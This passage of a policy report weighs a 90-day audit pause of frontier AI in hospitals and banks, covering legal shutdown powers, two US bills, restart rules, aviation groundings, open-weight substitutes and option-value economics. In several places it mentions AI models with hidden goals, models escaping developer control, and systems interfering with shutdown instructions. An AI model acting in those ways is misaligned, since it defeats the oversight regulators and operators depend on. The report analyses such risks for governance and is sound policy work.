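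The official reason for the postponement was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, and a standard would help a company decide how to measure accuracy and document the result. European standards bodies were originally supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* shows that they were still working on them when the postponement was approved.

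Europe had two years' notice of the EU's AI Act and still wasn't ready, which is a bad sign for any regulator that hopes to announce a 90-day pause and work out the tests once it has begun. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to a narrow pause, because the Act covers many industries in 27 countries, and a hospital can test the software that sorts its messages without a European standard. Industry also wanted the delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for two more years.

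### A window for the whole sector, or the riskiest uses first?

A sector-wide window has some advantages. If every bank has to stop and check at once, a careful bank doesn't lose customers to a careless one. Vendors can run shared tests for all their customers, and staff get checking time that their managers might otherwise never give them.

The main problem is capacity. Suppose a hospital has 40 uses of AI and one validation team that needs three weeks for each. The team can finish four in 90 days. Finishing all 40 in that time would take ten teams, and other hospitals would be trying to hire the same people. A fixed window would also be too long for an email assistant and far too short for a system that handles six admissions a day.

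Institutions could instead start with the uses that could do the most harm. The OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by consequences, autonomy and human oversight rather than technical sophistication. A simple agent that can send money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The hospital in the example would spend its 90 days on systems that sort patients or queue medical orders, and leave the email assistant until later.

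Under this approach, organisations would be tempted to classify their most profitable uses as low-risk. An AI scribe that begins by drafting notes may also later order tests without anyone reclassifying it as high-risk. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the list of high-risk uses itself and counting a tool as a new use whenever it gains a new power to act.

Validation doesn't last, which is a reason not to rely on a single audit period. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation. None consistently maintained its validated performance in use, although nobody had changed the models. The decline was more closely associated with changes in when and how data reached the system than with changes in the patients. Missing or late data gave an early warning, which hospitals can track daily without waiting for patient outcomes.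 Hospitals still need to decide when such a warning should lead them to stop using a system, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* finds that practical standards for this remain incomplete.

Validating the riskiest uses first seems better than setting one audit period for a whole sector, provided that hospitals and banks keep monitoring afterwards. A regulator could hold back new high-risk uses until they pass and give existing ones a deadline, while low-risk uses continue. High-volume uses could often meet a 90-day deadline if the hospital or bank had already agreed on error limits and hired checkers. Where cases are few, the regulator would do better to set a required number of trials instead of a deadline, and to require a person to approve every action until the system completes them.

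## Who could order a pause, and what would end it?

No US official has clear legal power to halt frontier AI across hospitals or banks for an audit. But the government has stopped one company's models, and sector regulators can forbid particular uses. Restarting is a bigger gap, because hardly any law covers how to turn a stopped system back on.

### What can the US government order today?

Federal policy's closest equivalent to an audit period is voluntary. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a framework for reviewing the most capable models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based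 on a classified test of their hacking abilities.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Government testers therefore can't use the framework to block a release, and the developer can go ahead after 30 days whatever the testers have found. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft allowed 90 days. Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text of an earlier version. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

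A hospital may still wait more than 30 days to buy a new model, because public release typically follows a period of partner access, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. But the executive order mostly pushes critical sectors to adopt AI faster. It directs Homeland Security officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

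Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Perez notes that the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. The directive barred only foreign nationals, so once developers could check nationality reliably, a similar one would not affect American hospitals' access. Export controls are therefore a poor basis for an audit pause.

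In September, Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord that recommends four layers of controls and audits. It contains nothing about halting a system.

### Stop buttons and shutdown orders elsewhere

Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The survey excludes laws, such as vehicle codes, that cover older activities now involving AI, so it understates what sector regulators can do.

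The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop an AI system among the organisation using it, national regulators and the European Commission. Providers of high-risk systems must build in a "stop" button or similar procedure, a duty that now starts in December 2027 at the earliest, but only the organisation using the system can press the button. National regulators can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and the company has at most 15 working days to comply. The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, this is probably the strongest existing power over a frontier model in any Western jurisdiction. But it applies to one developer's model at a time, so the Commission would have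 to act against several companies to halt frontier AI across a sector.

In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can order an emergency shutdown of an AI system to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Developers, providers and users must comply unless they have good cause not to. An agency could use this power against a medical system that was injuring patients, but not to audit a bank's AI as a precaution. The government can only recommend that companies build systems that can be shut down, so an agency might order a shutdown that nobody is equipped to carry out quickly.

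Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is the only one of these with special terms for critical sectors. Systems that were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. The authorities can suspend them before these deadlines if they find a risk of serious harm. After a serious incident, they can also require any system to be suspended, recalled or reassessed. A regulator elsewhere could copy this arrangement, which gives hospitals and banks time to adapt while still allowing their systems to be suspended.

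### What can sector regulators forbid?

Rules for a single sector can be narrower. Texas forbids firms that review treatment for health insurers from letting an automated system make any part of a decision against the patient. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in a 2024 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission not to use facial recognition in its stores for five years. California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. None of these measures required a developer to withdraw a model from other users.

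Regulators take a bigger legal risk if they halt a whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a new one that had the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the original order.

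A health regulator could face the same objection if it halted all hospital AI because one AI scribe had recorded symptoms that patients never reported. The order would be easier to defend if it covered only products that shared the faulty component, such as those built on the same model.

### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would give federal officials explicit power to stop a frontier model. Both reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties.

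Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

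| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developed with computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Those that sell access and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
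| Length | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
| Condition for restarting | Each order must state it | None |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to be audited yearly on whether they follow their own safety frameworks. For developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed organisation would also have to assess at least every six months whether their safeguards are adequate. These assessors could not block a model themselves, but they would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

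The Secretary could then issue a provisional order before any technical assessment was complete, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point. Without a renewal, the stop could last at most 135 days.

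Each order would have to state the criteria for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the risk. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria, and rule within 14 days on any request to lift it. Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. A developer might therefore lose more than a month of sales before it could challenge the order in court.

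The Secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes, so a halt in hospitals alone is conceivable. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to help create a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. An AI scribe that harmed hundreds of patients one at a time would not meet this definition. States could still regulate how hospitals and banks use AI, but they could not impose new auditing duties on developers.

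The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A directive like the one against Fable 5 would then be unenforceable unless the government could give a different reason for it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after determining that an incident had occurred. Incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and interference with an instruction to shut down. This is narrower than the power over systems "that can cause catastrophic harm" that Lieu's office describes in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The power would be useful in an emergency but not for auditing a model before anything goes wrong.

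The AI Kill Switch Act does more for organisations that depend on AI. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Developers would have to notify users of an order as far as practicable. But the bill sets no end date or restart condition. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal.

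### Will Congress pass either bill?

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Agreement was still hard to reach, and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. That probably improves the chances of a vote, and both bills already have Democratic backers. But a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and Trump's mixed statements in November leave it unclear whether he would sign one. He may particularly dislike the FRONTIER Act's limits on his freedom to act, since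 his administration has found informal pressure and export controls quick and effective.

Even if the FRONTIER Act became law early in 2027, developers would have until 2028 to complete the first audits. The emergency power has no such delay, so officials could stop a model long before the new auditors were ready to examine it.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

In his study of AI incidents, Perez also examined whether missing powers matter in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop a questionnaire and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex apply it separately to the other 1,400. He settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance and decided the hardest cases himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

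Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these, the 80% mentioned earlier. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 themselves, agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. The remaining 32 were automatic technical cut-offs.

In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm and 14% of those involving AI agents. New legal powers might therefore do more for bank customers than for hospital patients.

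These figures have several weaknesses:

- The database records harms that became public, so it probably misses many systems that someone stopped in time.
- Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, which raises the 80% figure.
- The two models agreed on what stopped a system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%.
- Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed and changed five.
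- He classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although reliable screening for them is not technically feasible either. A different choice would shrink the 506 considerably.

The study also concerns harm in progress, which is harder to stop than a product under planned review. Someone can interrupt a chatbot that is giving a patient dangerous advice only if they detect the conversation in time. A developer can pause a whole model for an audit without detecting any particular conversation, so legal authority probably matters more for a pause than it did in these incidents.

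### What must a restart rule contain?

A regulator could write a workable restart rule around four questions.

1. **What evidence is enough?** The rule should pose a question that testers can answer. Nobody can currently show that a frontier model is safe, so a rule that demands this would never let it return. Testers can show that a repaired filter blocks a known jailbreak in, say, 99% of attempts, or that a message sorter misses fewer than one urgent message in 1,000.

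2. **Who judges it?** The developer should not mark its own work, and the order should name one official who must decide. If several agencies have to agree, any of them can prolong the pause by doing nothing.

3. **Who gets the system back first?** Return can start where the loss is greatest or the risk is lowest. A hospital might restore its AI scribe in a few clinics whose doctors check every note, and extend it to the others if the error rate stays below the agreed limit.

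4. **What happens at the deadline?** If the model returns automatically, the developer can benefit from handing over its records slowly. If the pause continues automatically, an official can avoid a difficult decision by never making one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding, which is a reasonable way to end a pause. A regulator could add a rule that time auditors spend waiting for the developer does not count toward the order's time limit, much as the FDA excludes waiting time from its targets for reviewing medical devices. Stalling would then prolong the developer's own pause. Auditors would also need a limit on delay, such as a duty to list in the first week everything they require.

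### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation regulators have much more practice at restarting what they stop. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. China's regulator grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before any formal finding of cause.

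The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX set no return date. Boeing had to change the software, airlines had to retrain their pilots, and the FAA had to review and recertify the aircraft. The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, but each aircraft still needed every required correction before it could fly, as Perez describes. European regulators approved the plane's return in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Countries that impose a pause within three days of one another can therefore end it years apart, because each regulator judges the evidence for itself.

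Boeing had expected to release a software fix within weeks, but the FAA's ban lasted 20 months, mainly because the review kept uncovering more work. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found another computer fault that could push the nose down, and Boeing had to redesign the software so that two flight computers checked each other. Regulators also raised questions about wiring, and in January 2020 Boeing accepted that pilots needed simulator training after all. Critics had blamed the FAA for leaving too much of the original certification to Boeing, so the agency had good reason to check more of the work itself and refuse to promise a date. The pandemic then slowed the final stages.

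The Boeing 787 returned to service much faster. The FAA grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents and allowed flights again about three months later, once operators had modified the battery system. Investigators still did not know exactly why the batteries had failed, but Boeing had enclosed them in steel boxes and vented the smoke outside, which would contain a fire whatever its cause.

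A jailbreak resembles the 787's battery problem because a developer may be able to contain it with a new filter without understanding why the model responds as it does. Suspected hidden goals are more like the 737 MAX's problems, since each deeper check may reveal something else to investigate. A regulator could plausibly promise to limit a pause to 90 days for a jailbreak, but it would be unwise to do so for suspected hidden goals.

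### A permanent pause or a pointless one?

Opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. An official who lets a model return to use too early may take the blame for a disaster, whereas the harm from waiting is spread across thousands of hospitals and customers who may not know whom to blame. Even after a pause formally ends, activity may not resume promptly. The Interior Department lifted its second drilling moratorium in October 2010, ahead of schedule, but did not approve a new permit for the kind of well the moratorium had covered until the end of February 2011. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

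Supporters fear the opposite, that the end date will arrive before the auditors have learned anything. This is likely if the pause begins before anyone has hired auditors, arranged access or agreed what to test. Developers lose money every day of the pause and will press for release, while the people a faulty model might harm usually don't know they are at risk and can't lobby. Under the voluntary 30-day review, a developer can release a model while serious questions remain open.

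A longer pause makes the first outcome more likely and a shorter one makes the second more likely, so changing the length can't solve both problems. Requiring a justification for every extension works better. A regulator could allow one 90-day pause and a single extension, and require a written explanation of what the auditors have found, what they still need to know and why more time would help. If the auditors found a fault that nobody could repair, more time would not help, and the regulator should propose an ordinary ban, which the developer could challenge in court, instead of renewing the pause.

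## Would a narrow pause hold if development, rivals and open models carried on?

A narrow pause could hold inside hospitals and banks if it bound them as well as the developers. It would do almost nothing to slow AI development, at home or abroad. People who want to prevent superintelligence see that as a fatal flaw, but it also means a country could check its hospitals' AI without losing much ground to rivals.

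### Would users simply switch?

Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to control, and they are only a few months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the day when a closed model on public sale first reached an open-weight model's score on a set of general tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, trailed by 93 days, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by 177 days.

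Other measures give a longer gap than Kimi's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, puts it at about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills. Developers' unreleased models may be further ahead, but hospitals cannot buy them.

A lag of a few months hardly matters for drafting a doctor's notes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. If a regulator ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop serving hospitals, a software vendor could probably move its AI scribe to one of these unaudited models within weeks.

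A hold on new releases would also freeze the closed models on sale while open-weight ones kept improving, so after 90 days a free download might match the best closed model on sale. Security teams have the most to lose because, unless the hold exempted them, their lead over attackers who use open-weight models would shrink from six or seven months to three or four.

Banning open-weight models would not solve the problem, because nobody can take back the copies people have already downloaded. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

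### What can a rule on operators stop?

A rule that binds hospitals and banks can restrict a task instead of a model. It might bar hospitals from letting AI sort patients' messages unless the system is on an approved list, whoever made it and wherever it runs. That would cover open-weight models and rival products without anyone having to decide which models count as frontier.

| Way round the pause | If developers may not sell to the sector | If the sector may not use AI for the task |
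|---|---|---|
| Switching to a rival's model | Stopped, if the ban covers every developer | Stopped |
| Running an open-weight model | Not stopped once copies are in circulation | Stopped, if inspectors can find it |
| A vendor quietly changing the model in its product | Not stopped if the new model is open-weight | Stopped, if the vendor must disclose its models |
| Staff using chatbots on their own phones | Not stopped, because the public can still buy them | Forbidden, but hard to prevent |
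| Patients or customers using chatbots themselves | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The list would have to include approved fallbacks, such as an older tool the hospital has already tested. Otherwise a general ban on AI could remove the system staff were meant to fall back on.

If such a rule fails, the most likely reason is that staff use AI tools on their personal phones. US privacy law already restricts what hospital staff may share with a company that has no contract to protect patients' records, so a pause would add a second prohibition to one that some staff may be ignoring. Some Italians looked for ways round the ChatGPT block, and workers are more likely to do the same if a pause leaves them with much more typing. A pause that lets clinicians keep an approved older scribe would therefore probably hold better than one that leaves them without any.

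Whether employees using chatbots on their phones would defeat the purpose of a pause depends on the task. A nurse who asks a chatbot to explain a rare disease is using it much like a search engine. A bank's most dangerous uses of AI, such as in payment systems, are also the easiest to stop because they can't run on an employee's phone.

### Would China gain?

Rivals would gain little from a pause limited to sectors such as hospitals and banks, because American developers would keep training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of China's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even a 90-day halt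 to all American training would therefore use up only about half of the lead.

A narrow pause could still cost developers money they would have spent on research. If health and finance bring in 20% of a developer's revenue, a 90-day ban on all sales to them would cost it about 5% of a year's revenue. A freeze on new uses would cost much less, since existing customers would keep paying. If the rule covered every supplier, Chinese companies would not pick up the lost sales in the United States. But hospitals abroad might be more inclined to choose a Chinese model if they came to see American ones as unreliable.

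US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a good argument against stopping research only in America, but it has little bearing on whether a hospital in Ohio should wait three months before letting AI order medical tests. The US government also has more direct ways to protect the lead. In the same week, it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad.

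China is also unlikely to join a slowdown. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that when Amodei called for one in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. But around the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. The Chinese government may well want tight controls on AI in its own banks, whatever it thinks of limits on research.

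### What have governments agreed?

No international agreement so far requires anyone to pause. The September summit between Trump and Xi in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments decided to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also planned to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A warning through the channel could give a regulator a reason to stop a model, but neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

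The text of the Paris Call of 9 November goes further. Its developer signatories promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use", and the text gives pauses as an example. The promise covers only operations within a developer's control, which leaves out every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. A developer could therefore keep its promise by building shutdown mechanisms without ever using them.

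Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). A country could complete several 90-day pauses before that framework existed.

A regulator doesn't have to wait for any of this, because the hospitals and banks are in its own country. International cooperation could still make a pause shorter. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If British testers had already examined a model's safeguards, a Norwegian regulator could spend its 90 days on how Norwegian hospitals use the model.

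### Does a narrow pause stop the wrong thing?

Staff at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argue that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment, and must do so worldwide. A model capable of escaping human control could do so inside the company that built it, before any hospital could buy it, so blocking its release would come too late. They also expect a race for superintelligence to make every competitor cut corners on safety, even a group of democracies in the lead, and to give whoever is losing a reason to attack first. Amadori, who works for ControlAI but wrote *The Three Filters* in a personal capacity, thinks almost every plan for surviving superintelligence ends in war, extinction or permanent dictatorship.

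A withdrawal might even speed up development slightly. Developers can run experiments on the same chips they use to serve customers, so a developer that lost its hospital customers for 90 days could use some of the idle chips to develop its next model.

All this is a sound objection to presenting a narrow pause as protection against superintelligence, but it is much weaker against a pause with a more modest aim. Even a simple hospital system can kill a patient by putting a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, and a halt to training would leave it running. Checking the system before the hospital relies on it addresses that danger even if AI development continues.

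The two dangers also overlap. A model that pursues goals of its own can do more damage if somebody has connected it to a power grid or a payment system. Rules on which systems AI may enter, and what it may do there without a person's approval, would limit the harm even if the model had learned its bad behaviour before release. Such rules would not help if the model escaped from its developer's computers and broke into the grid.

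A more practical worry is that politicians could announce a 90-day review of hospital AI and treat the larger problem as settled. That would be harder if the order stated plainly that it covered untested uses and did not restrict development.

### A broader halt that keeps today's models

Scher and colleagues propose almost the reverse of a narrow pause. They would stop the training of more powerful models and leave existing ones in use. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and required approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would limit new models to about a quarter of that.

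Such a limit would not last by itself, because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The halt might last for decades.

Under this plan, a hospital would keep its AI scribe but might wait many years for a much better one. Nobody would check the existing scribe unless the health regulator did so separately. The plan also assumes that no existing model could cause a catastrophe in use. If one could, Scher and colleagues say governments would also have to control the use of finished models, which would be more intrusive.

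Those proposing a wider agreement acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The agreement would also end the United States' lead and hurt financial markets. A sector pause would require far less of governments and would not prevent a wider agreement later.

### What happens when the pause ends?

Developers would keep developing models during a pause, so customers could face a larger jump in capability when it ended. Finke describes a version of this problem for limits on training. If developers are confident that a limit will lapse on a fixed date, they can use the time to prepare for a surge. He rates a fixed end date as easy to verify and familiar from other treaties, but a poor guide to whether the risk has fallen.

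A hold on new releases could make the surge larger still, because developers would have finished models waiting. Anthropic's 2026 releases give a rough idea of the size. On Raschka's scale, Fable 5 scored at least 323 in June, Fable 5.1 at least 337 at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 368 by 3 December. A hold from the end of August to early December would have kept both later models off the market, and customers would then have gone straight from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Many hospitals skip versions anyway, so a jump of that size would not be unusual for them.

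The bigger difficulty is that auditors may finish examining a model just as its successor is ready. The developer will want to sell the successor, which nobody outside the company has checked. A regulator could at first allow only the audited version to be sold, but then customers would get a model that was already out of date. Embedded evaluators would reduce the problem because they could start examining the successor during its training. Either way, the rule for ending the pause should apply to each version separately.

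A gradual return, like the clinic-by-clinic one suggested earlier for an AI scribe, would also make the jump less abrupt and faults easier to trace. Finke likewise imagines governments raising a training limit in steps instead of abolishing it at once.

Finke recommends an international limit that would last far longer than a 90-day pause. The agreement would end after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is longer than the 90-day pause and roughly the time in which the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre. None of the treaties he surveyed, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, sets conditions for ending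 its restrictions once they have achieved their purpose. A sector pause could have much clearer conditions for ending, since one regulator can decide them and the questions are narrower.

### What could inspectors check?

Checking which models a hospital or a bank runs is far easier than checking whether another country is training one. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would require intelligence agencies to find the world's existing AI chips, and inspectors to have continuing physical access to data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, to detect research that leaves no trace in a data centre.

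An inspector at a hospital could start with its contracts and invoices, then ask each vendor to state which model answered which requests. The hospital's network records would show whether its computers were still sending data to an AI company. A vendor that lied would risk a fine and the loss of its customers.

An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers would not show up in that traffic, but the largest models need expensive equipment. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, a purchase an inspector could find in the accounts. Smaller models run on much cheaper machines and would be easier to hide, as would a model rented from an obscure cloud company.

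The regulator wouldn't have to visit every site. If 5% of hospitals were breaking the rule, and an inspection reliably revealed it, inspecting 60 hospitals at random would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Phone use would still be hard to detect, because a clinician who uses a chatbot over a mobile connection may leave no sign of it in the hospital's records.

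## When is a delay worth its cost?

Even a pause that a regulator can enforce may be a mistake, because people go without the system's benefits while it lasts. Broadly, a delay is worthwhile if it is likely to reveal something that would change the decision, and if the decision would be hard to undo. If a hospital can quickly and cheaply remove a system that turns out to be faulty, it may do better to start using the system at once and watch it closely.

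### The value of waiting

Waiting has a value of its own when a choice can't be undone and better information is coming. Economists call this option value. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry each developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that someone could clear for farming. If the forest turns out to contain valuable genetic information, preserving it is worth 320 and clearing it later is worth 140. If it doesn't, preserving it is worth 60 and clearing it later is still worth 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting to find out and then choosing the better option is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing never to clear the forest. Clearing it today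 therefore has to be worth more than 230, not just 190, to be the better choice.

Delay gains nothing if nobody will know more at the end of it. The argument for delay also doesn't rule out irreversible actions. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's explanation that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and that one then weighs those reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

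### Why the most dangerous sectors should adopt last

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors using it can't switch back and suffer continuing damage. A more capable technology does more damage. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

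A sector should adopt the new technology once

gain from using it now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The loss is everything a stuck sector would suffer and forgo from then on, discounted to the present. It is largest in the sectors where the damage would be greatest, so they should wait longest. On this reasoning, companies should adopt AI for office emails well before grid operators adopt it for controlling power lines.

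If potential damages are large, faster progress in AI eventually becomes a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster progress increases the damage from a disaster, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the value of what the technology produces, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt it more quickly.

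Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example with a 20% chance of a disaster that would strike after 20 years on average and cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using AI could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

These figures do little to support a 90-day pause. At that rate of learning, 90 days without a disaster would lower the estimated probability of one from 20% to 19.8%. The model supports letting dangerous sectors adopt AI years after the others. A pause of a few months is useful only if auditors learn much faster than people would by waiting.

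### Waiting for an audit

An invented example shows how good the audit has to be. Suppose a system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.1, it has a hidden flaw that causes 150 in harm if nobody can remove it. Deploying the system now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average.

The hospital could instead wait one period for an audit that catches the flaw with probability *d*. If the system is sound, the hospital gets 10 in the second period. If the audit catches a flaw, the hospital never uses the system and gets nothing. If the audit misses it, the hospital gets 10 − 150 = −140. Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 14(1 − *d*), which is 3.4 if the audit catches 60% of flaws and 7.6 if it catches 90%. The audit has to catch about 71% of flaws to be worth the wait.

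Now suppose the flaw always shows after one period and the hospital can then remove the system, at a loss of 30. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) = 16, while waiting for even a perfect audit is worth only 9. So although a good audit strengthens the case for a pause, a good fallback can make the pause unnecessary.

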